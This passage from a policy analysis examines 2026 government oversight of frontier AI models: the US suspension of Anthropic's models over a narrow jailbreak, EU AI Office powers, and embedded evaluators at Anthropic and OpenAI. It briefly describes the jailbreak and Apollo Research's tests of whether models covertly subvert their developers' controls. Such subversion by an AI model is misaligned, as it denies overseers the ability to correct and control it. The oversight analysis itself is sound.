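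All of this is voluntary, and the order bars reading Section 3 as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so if officials kept a developer's model for 40 days, the developer could not sue based on the order alone. An earlier version had a 90-day review, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, and Trump called off a signing in May because he did not want to slow innovation.

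The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short.

### Ninety minutes to suspend two models

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum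 of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a brief by a non-profit that is suing for records about the order. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality.

Lutnick relied on export control law, which normally governs the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, rather than on the new order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The department could therefore take a model off the market without such a review, whereas the order required the NSA's director to consult at least three other officials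 before making his determination.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed both the evidence and the decision. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive, and said the method had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

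Anthropic added that its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release. None had found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. This is consistent with the report of a narrow one, and Anthropic had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks were possible. Its main objection was that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

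An independent team could have tested part of this quickly by giving the same code to a jailbroken Fable and to GPT-5.5 and comparing the flaws each found. If the flaws matched, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. No test could settle whether a narrow jailbreak justifies a recall, because that depends on how much risk the government will accept.

### How the controls came off

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but did not mention an exemption for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements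 again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that an export will reach someone who should not have it. Fable was available to the public again the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to filter requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* attributes the jailbreak report to Amazon. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

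| Test or evidence | Who appears to have had the results | Who described it publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Fable's safeguards before release | Anthropic and the testers, including the US government and AISI | Anthropic |
| CAISI's test of the model, days before the suspension | CAISI | Transformer, with some caution |
| Amazon's jailbreak report | The government and Anthropic | Anthropic |
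| CAISI's test of the old and new safeguards | CAISI and Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Evaluation of diversion risks | The Commerce Department | Lutnick, without the results |

The first two rows may partly describe the same work. Most of what the public knows about these tests comes from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a favourable account. CAISI could have confirmed or corrected that account if officials had allowed it to publish.

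If Anthropic reported CAISI's view correctly, that view cannot explain both decisions, because CAISI thought highly of the safeguards in place when the suspension began. Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence. It described a struggle among people who could influence the president, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access. Parts of this account rely on earlier press reports and unnamed sources, and no published document confirms that Bessent and Wiles pressed the department.

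The technical evidence probably mattered more to the repair than to the suspension. Amazon's report identified a specific weakness and Anthropic fixed it, which is a good reason to lift a restriction on Fable. But Lutnick also obtained a promise of cooperation on future releases, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision to lift it. He was directing Anthropic's conduct throughout. Whether export law allowed this is a separate question from whether he improperly influenced the testers, and no public evidence suggests that he told CAISI what to find.

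### GPT-5.6: a limit without an order

Around the time Mythos returned to its first partners, OpenAI agreed to release its forthcoming models only to partners the government had vetted. Protect Democracy, citing a CNBC report of 26 June, notes that the government requested this without any public order. According to Transformer, the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6, with CAISI again only peripherally involved.

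Outside testers had examined the model by then. METR published its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol on the day of the CNBC report, but they are little help in judging whether the model was too dangerous as a hacking tool. The vulnerabilities AISI found are more relevant, though they don't show what the White House wanted to see before it agreed to a wider release.

OpenAI could legally have refused the request. But it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models worldwide with 90 minutes' notice, under a power that the government could presumably use again. A company in that position may reasonably comply without being threatened. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' compliance with the order.

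The administration's language had also changed. The president's order had disclaimed any power of preclearance. Within a month of its signing, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Miami Herald.

### Setting the threshold and applying it

A government can properly decide how much hacking ability it will tolerate, just as it could set a time-horizon threshold before METR tests a model. But under the order, the same small group sets the threshold, judges models against it and influences what happens next, and nobody outside can see whether the threshold has changed. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this arrangement leaves no outside party with the technical expertise to catch errors.

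The NSA cannot block a release by itself. But once the NSA considers a model covered, the government can ask for 30 days' access and can help choose the first recipients, and the Commerce Department can impose export controls. The NSA's director consults the head of the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House. That office also receives developers' confidential customer lists, and its staff have answered requests for the framework documents.

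Suppose the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and a model is covered if it solves at least 60 (these numbers are invented). One model solves 65, and officials ask its developer to wait. Another solves only 55, but officials distrust its developer, so they lower the threshold to 50 and ask that developer to wait too. The public sees two delayed models and cannot tell that a finding led to the first delay and a political decision led to the second. Officials could also raise the threshold for a company they liked.

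The developer also has a reason to shape what it reports. A developer might put its chance of being covered at 40% and expect another alarming test result to raise that to 60%. If being covered means losing 30 days, reporting the result means losing six more days on average. The developer can avoid this loss by leaving the result out, or by testing the model with weaker tools so that the result never arises. It may also decline to take part, particularly since the Congressional Research Service expects participants to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results.

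Keeping the threshold secret prevents a developer from aiming just below it. But a developer that cannot see the threshold may understate everything to be safe. Developers that go through several reviews will also learn roughly where it lies, which gives established companies an advantage over new ones.

The framework covers closed models, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), so a model that anyone can download would fall outside it even if the model passed every hacking task. This choice seems clearly political. The government may have good reasons for it, such as the difficulty of controlling a model after its release, but these have nothing to do with how well the model hacks.

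### Reasons for a classified test

Some secrecy is easy to defend because a realistic hacking benchmark may contain working attacks on real software. Publishing it would help criminals, as well as developers who wanted to train on the answers. Publishing even a bare threshold could reveal to a hostile government which abilities the United States considers decisive. These are stronger reasons to hide the tasks than to hide every result. For example, AISI has published how often Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack, but has not given readers the means to carry one out.

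The NSA also knows things that civilian testers do not, including how foreign intelligence services operate and which weaknesses those services have not yet found. Anthropic said other models could find the same flaws as Fable, but it could judge only from public information. An official might have known that one of those "minor" flaws affected a sensitive system. That would justify withholding the details from the public, but not from Anthropic employees with security clearances, who need to know what to fix.

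Supporters of the new arrangement can also point out that CAISI apparently tested Fable days before the suspension, but nobody had to consider its findings. An agency is harder to ignore when its judgement can start a 30-day review. Congress could achieve the same effect by requiring the Commerce Department to respond in writing to CAISI's findings before it restricts or clears a model, and to give its reasons if it rejects them.

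A threshold can be checked even if it is classified. The NSA could file its tasks and scoring rule with an inspector general before each review, and the inspector general could later confirm publicly that neither had changed. The government could also publish whether it considered a model covered and whether officials asked for a delay on technical or other grounds. These disclosures would reveal little to an attacker and make it much harder to hide a change in the threshold.

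### The withheld framework

The administration has so far published much less than that. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, it finished the framework by the start of August, and in September neither it nor the developers had to publish a review's results or even confirm that the review had taken place. The public knew that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra only because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said so, calling the process "productive".

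Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. It later narrowed its request to the framework's text, the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

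The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small news site, describes the list:

| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, internal deliberation |
| A draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Presidential communications, legal advice |
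| 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, commercial confidentiality |

The messages about trusted partners on the list begin on 25 June, more than five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing companies for early access before they had finished the rules for doing so. The government also said it draws the partners from developers' confidential customer lists, which gives a developer some influence over who benefits and gives the White House a detailed view of that developer's business.

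The case for secrecy is stronger for customer lists than for the framework itself. The lists are commercially sensitive, and naming the companies that protect critical systems might make them targets. Protect Democracy argues that the order classifies only the benchmark. The text supports this, because the word "classified" appears in the clause on testing but not in the clause on the voluntary framework. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported that in September a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy by saying that officials need not broadcast things "just because" they are unclassified. By October the government was claiming that disclosure could gravely damage national security.

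The government says it cannot separate out any releasable passage from the seven pages. That is difficult to believe, because the president announced the document's main features in June, including the 30 days and the trusted partners. A judge can examine the records privately and may still accept the claim. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on it.

### Research centres as outside assessors

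The Federation of American Scientists proposed a way to check the NSA's work without publishing it. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors of the evaluation standards. These centres include MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and experience in cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

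This would give the NSA a competent critic. An assessor could discover that the benchmark rewarded a model for finding a flaw that any basic scanner would catch, or that testers had left out a tool an attacker would certainly use. In the case of the Fable jailbreak, the assessor could have run the comparison with GPT-5.5 and given both sides the result in writing.

However, the centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Pentagon sponsors several of them and also contains the NSA, so a centre it sponsors would be criticising part of its own sponsor if it repeatedly found fault with the benchmark. The centres' existing relationships with the agencies let them start quickly but may make them reluctant to object. Congress could reduce this problem by paying for the assessments separately, barring the NSA from editing them, and sending each one to the intelligence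 committees as well as to the agency.

Time is another constraint. If a thorough evaluation takes 20 business days, it uses 28 of the 30 calendar days, leaving too little time for a second team to do its own afterwards. The centres would do better to check the benchmark before they receive any model, then repeat a small sample of the tests during each review.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria that define trusted partners by what they do. A regional electricity company could then see whether it qualified and challenge a refusal, without the government naming the companies it had accepted. This seems the easiest part of the proposal to adopt, because describing who needs early protection doesn't reveal how to attack them.

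In the administration's voluntary accord of 29 September, six companies promised to use an independent external auditor and to have a committee of their own board oversee the results (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Such an auditor could check a company's safeguards, but the accord gives it no role in checking the NSA's threshold. On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due at the start of February 2027.

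## The EU AI Office: compulsory requests for information and evaluations

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, compel a developer to answer questions and open its model to testers, and fine one that refuses or misleads. The Commission exercises these powers largely through its AI Office. They took effect on 2 August 2026. British and American testers, by contrast, need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model.

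Until then, the Commission also depended on developers' consent. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access. A Commission spokesman avoided a question about whether the Commission had asked Anthropic for access.

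The powers cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most capable ones, known in the act as models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from cyberattack. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

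### From dialogue to a fine

The Office's powers are "designed to escalate in sequence", according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. But the Office may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk without first asking for documents.

| Step | When the Office may use it | What it must put in writing | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Before a request, an evaluation or a measure | Nothing specified | No specific penalty |
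| Information request (Article 91) | To assess compliance, or when the scientific panel shows a need | Legal basis, purpose, information wanted, deadline, possible fines | A fine for not answering, or for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline, possible fines, technical terms of access | A fine for not giving access |
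| Corrective measure (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Article 93 has no list | A fine for not complying |
| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach | Preliminary findings, before the decision | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Structured dialogue is the least formal step and has the fewest safeguards. The Office can use it before an evaluation to ask about a provider's internal tests and safeguards. The act does not require a written record, so an official could tell the provider which result the Office expects and nothing would document it. An invitation to a dialogue restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine. Article 101 also penalises misleading information, and its wording might cover statements made in a dialogue.

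An information request under Article 91 of the EU AI Act leaves a record and obliges the developer to supply whatever documents or further information the European Commission needs to assess compliance. Lawyers may reply on the developer's behalf, but the developer remains responsible for errors and omissions.

The penalty for incomplete answers is useful because a developer can mislead with accurate figures. If the Office asked OpenAI for every time-horizon estimate it held for GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI sent only the 11-hour figure, the answer would be accurate but incomplete. The protection depends on how carefully officials word the request. If the Office asked only for "the time horizon", OpenAI could argue that one figure was enough.

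Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. For developers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. Even a €600 million fine may not deter a developer that expects to escape detection. If it thinks the Commission has a 5% chance of discovering an omitted result, its expected fine is at most €30 million, which might be less than the cost of delaying a release.

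### Testing with an employee's access

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* added detailed rules in July 2026.

Under that regulation, a decision requiring access must specify the technical means, the parts of the model, the conditions and the time limit. Testers may get the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the systems that host it. They may also get all the access that the developer's employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially hinder the evaluation. The Commission sets these terms rather than the developer, so its testers need not accept a limit like the four business days that SecureBio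 had with Astra.

The Commission may also require a developer to switch off logs of what the testers do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This stops the developer from learning the test questions and training a model on them. But logs are useful when a test goes wrong, as an AISI test did in July. If the developer's logs are off, the testers need to keep complete logs of their own that someone else can inspect later.

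Before it appoints an outside expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, which is sensible because a strict ban would exclude many of the people who have tested frontier models.

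A developer can submit a written objection to an expert. The regulation lists three grounds on which the Commission may end an appointment: serious new doubts about the expert's independence, poor protection of confidential information, and clear proof from the developer that the expert does not meet the criteria. An unwelcome finding is not among them, although the Commission could decline to hire the expert again.

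The regulation does much less to protect the expert from the Commission. It has no rule on who writes the final report, whether officials may edit it, or whether anyone must publish it. If an expert found that a model's safeguards work, nothing in the regulation would expressly stop an official from asking for a different conclusion.

### Ordering a change to the model

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer take measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation gave rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Oddly, Article 93 does not make this more drastic step depend on an evaluation.

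During a dialogue about such measures, a developer may offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This can fix a weakness quickly, but it also gives both sides a reason to settle before anyone has established how serious the weakness was.

The July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. These conditions are more demanding than those the American government publicly met when it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to restrict Fable and Mythos. But the regulation guarantees no minimum notice for an interim measure. A developer might argue that the AI Act authorised the Commission to write procedures for fines, not to give itself an emergency power. The Commission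 could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

The procedure for fines is slower. The Commission must send its preliminary findings to the developer. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, plus evidence. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see unredacted documents in the file, as long as they don't share them with the developer. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

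However, the developer has no right to see the internal documents and correspondence of the Commission or its scientific panel. If an official had pressed an expert to change a conclusion, the best evidence would probably be there. The Commission may disclose these documents when it needs them to prove an infringement, but it has less reason to disclose evidence that its own officials applied pressure.

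### The scientific panel and its alerts

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel advises the Office on evaluation methods and on which models pose systemic risks. It can also send the Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model, and the Office must respond.

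The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk group. The alert must give the developer's contact point, the facts and the panel's reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires more than half the panel's members to vote for the alert. The Office must decide within two weeks of receiving the complete alert whether to use its powers or close the matter.

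If at least a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The Office decides whether the demand is necessary and proportionate, and must give the panel reasons if it refuses. The rules do not explicitly require it to give reasons when it closes an alert, even though an alert may be the panel's most serious warning.

Confidentiality makes it harder for the panel to agree on alerts. Only the member leading a task and two contributors may see information a developer supplied at the panel's request. An alert from the full panel needs 31 votes. If the alert relied on that information, at least 28 of the members voting for it would have to trust their colleagues' account of evidence they could not read.

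Panel members may not work for a developer, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year terms. They must also publish declarations of interest. Article 68 of the act forbids them to seek or take instructions from anyone in their work for the panel, which should keep officials as well as companies from influencing its warnings.

The Commission still has some leverage over the panel. It appoints and reappoints the members, names the chair after hearing the panel's recommendation, and helps run the secretariat. It pays members for tasks the Office requests but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, so they have more financial incentive to answer the Office's questions than to raise new ones.

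The ban on instructions may not cover an expert the Commission hires to evaluate a model, even if that expert sits on the panel. Article 92 requires these experts to meet the act's criteria on competence, objectivity and independence from developers, but the ban appears elsewhere and refers to the panel's own tasks. The Commission could remove the doubt by writing the same ban into every evaluator's contract.

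### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else applying the act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. The July regulation applies these data rules to outside experts too. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, the aim is "trustful and constructive cooperation" among those who apply the law.

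The confidentiality duty makes it easier for a developer to hand over a frank report, since competitors should never see it. But it is also a convenient reason to publish nothing. The Commission could instead prepare a short public summary of each confidential report.

If the Commission deletes raw transcripts as soon as it has written its conclusions, nobody can later check whether the transcripts supported them. The need to check a finding should count as a reason to keep the data, at least until any court case has ended.

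### What the Code of Practice adds

The Office would learn little if it had to demand every document separately, but a voluntary Code of Practice gives it a regular supply of them. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Meta did not, and Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Signing is one way to demonstrate compliance with the act, and developers that don't sign must find another.

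Under the safety chapter, a developer of a systemic-risk model must normally give the Office a model report by the time it releases the model in the EU. The report describes the model, its risks, the tests and safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it acts in good faith and provides an interim version on time. The Office gets this material routinely, so a developer has less reason to take a request for it as a sign of displeasure.

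The chapter also requires the developer to have independent external evaluators test the model before release, in addition to running its own tests. This isn't required if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and publicly but found no qualified evaluator. Evaluators need adequate access, information, computing power and time. The code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time.

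The model report must include the external evaluators' reports where they are available and confidentiality allows, so that officials can read the evaluators' own words beside the developer's summary. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. But the developer usually chooses the evaluator and assembles the model report, so the Office needs its Article 91 power to ask about tests left out of it.

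After release, developers must also give outside evaluators free access for research into the model's risks. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain safety and disclosure rules, and they normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. These protections against developers are useful, but the code contains no equivalent protections against a government that dislikes a finding.

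### Which questions can a developer refuse?

The AI Act does not list questions that a developer may decline to answer. EU competition law is the closest guide, because the Commission has long used compulsory questions to investigate cartels.

In *Orkem* (1989), the Commission had questioned a French chemicals company about a suspected cartel among plastics producers. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could compel a company to provide facts and hand over existing documents, even if they helped to prove an infringement. But the Commission could not compel answers that would amount to admitting the infringement, which it has to prove itself. The Court therefore upheld questions about who had attended meetings but annulled others about the purpose of the measures the producers had taken.

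In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court annulled a Commission demand for information because it described the suspected infringements too briefly, vaguely and generically. The Commission had sent the cement maker a very long questionnaire more than two years after its first inspections in the industry. Without knowing what the Commission suspects, a company cannot judge whether the information is necessary, and a court cannot review the demand.

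If the same rules applied to AI developers, they would probably produce these results:

| Question to a developer | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Give all results of this test, including discarded runs. | The developer must answer. |
| Send the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. | The developer must send them, even if they are damaging. |
| Confirm that your safeguards were inadequate. | The developer may refuse, because this could admit a breach. |
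| What did you hope to achieve by leaving out the failed runs? | The developer can probably refuse to explain its purpose. |
| Send everything you have on safety. | The developer can challenge the lack of a precise purpose. |

The question about safeguards is the clearest case if it concerns security, because the act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and a developer that confirmed its protection was inadequate would be admitting the infringement almost word for word. The Office would lose little by asking instead which attacks the developer had tried, how often they succeeded, and how the developer responded. The Office could then reach its own conclusion and defend it in court.

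To satisfy *HeidelbergCement*, the Office could write that it is examining whether the developer tested a particular model for unaided attacks on computer networks before releasing it in March, and then list the results it wants. A vaguer purpose, such as "We are checking compliance with the AI Act", would be much easier to challenge. A precise purpose reveals what officials suspect, but that drawback seems acceptable because the developer can then dispute the suspicion openly instead of guessing which answer would please the Office.

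No EU court appears to have applied either case to a request under the AI Act, and a court might accept a broader purpose for such a request than it would in a competition investigation. A competition investigation starts with a suspected infringement, but the Office may ask questions as part of routine supervision or investigate a dangerous model whose developer has broken no rule.

The act also obliges developers to judge their own risks, so a court would have to decide whether the Office, by asking "Do you consider this risk acceptable, and why?", is seeking an admission or only a document the law already requires. *Orkem* covers facts a company knows and documents it has, so it does not settle whether the Office can order a developer to run a new test and report the result. An evaluation under Article 92 would be the safer way to get a new test result.

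It is also unclear how early a developer can go to court. Article 91 does not require a request to mention any right of appeal. A developer could argue, as American recipients of government demands sometimes can, that it may challenge a binding request immediately. If the court disagreed, the developer would have to risk a fine to challenge the request.

### The requests of August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed the requests to Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de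 sécurité*, but did not name the recipients.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. Its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. The talks were voluntary, but declining them seems to have made a formal request more likely.

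Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". That title could easily mislead, because replying to a simple request from ESMA is voluntary, whereas the rules for general-purpose models oblige the developer to answer. The Office could avoid the confusion by stating on the first page whether a reply is compulsory.

On 11 October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It said the replies concerned safety and security, whereas Mondaq links that figure to copyright. The requests may have overlapped, since Mätzler says developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties.

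Virkkunen said the Commission was also guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this should take. Such guidance is proper if it applies to every company and comes before the results. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine or a compulsory evaluation of a general-purpose model. It had published neither its requests nor the replies, so outsiders could not check whether it had asked for evidence or suggested conclusions.

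### One office that asks, tests and punishes

Written requests restrain officials in ways that a phone call from a minister's office does not. The Office must state its purpose before it sees the answer, and a court can later compare that purpose with what the Office did. When OpenAI limited its models at the White House's request, there was no public order to examine.

Yet the same Office can request information, evaluate the model, recommend a measure and prepare the case for a fine. Suppose its staff suspect that a developer's safeguards are weak and open a case. If they find nothing wrong in the first evaluation, they have a reason to try a harsher test, because an all-clear would make their suspicion look mistaken, even if they are acting in good faith. The developer would face repeated tests, and readers of the final report might see only the last one.

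Competition law has long let one body both investigate and punish. In *Menarini* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar arrangement in Italy because a court could fully review the fine. Combining the roles is also useful in practice because people who have studied a model know what to ask next. But court review helps only developers that contest a case until there is a decision. A developer that agrees to binding commitments to avoid a fine may never challenge the underlying finding in court.

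Pressure can also push towards milder findings. The Office is part of the Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States for the EU. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. Meanwhile, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its AI powers early. An evaluator inside the Office could be criticised for either a mild or a severe report.

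The EU's ban on interference with credit ratings offers a stronger model. A similar rule for AI evaluations would let evaluators decide their methods and what their reports say. The Office could adopt much of this without new legislation by separating its testers from the staff who prepare fines, settling the test plan before it has results, and placing the evaluators' original report in the file that the developer's lawyers see. Separate teams would work more slowly, so urgent cases might need an exception.

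The rule would also need to cover private evaluators, even though Article 91 does not oblige them to answer the Office. If METR tests a model for a developer, the Office can use Article 91 to demand METR's report from the developer, but not to question METR. The Office may therefore never learn about a concern that METR left out of the report because of its contract with the developer.

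## Private evaluators and auditors: what reaches a government

METR's contracts with developers also limit what it can tell other governments. Such contracts became more important in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Evaluators who work there can see much more than those who query a finished model, but most of what they see is confidential.

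### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly question a redaction if it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

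Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who study whether models act against their developer's intentions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The company compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. METR's access resembles an inspector's, but a bank inspector works for the regulator and reports to it, whereas METR is a private body that publishes what it can.

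Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for its evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier would receive less information than METR but, like METR, could publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, so a government that reads its review will know that Anthropic permitted its publication.

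OpenAI described its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". The agreements give evaluators some of the material OpenAI's researchers use, but each for a limited purpose.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
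| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
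| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Under the terms, quoted by the AI blog thezvi, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

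OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Readers of the final report will therefore need to know what Apollo asked for and did not get, as well as what OpenAI later removed.

METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed, which was a broad survey of models' misbehaviour. Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment, and it and OpenAI intend to hold a second of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would see how test results inform decisions to release a model. The second assessment would probably be the most useful to a government, because it would show whether OpenAI acts on its findings.

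### Using what employees say

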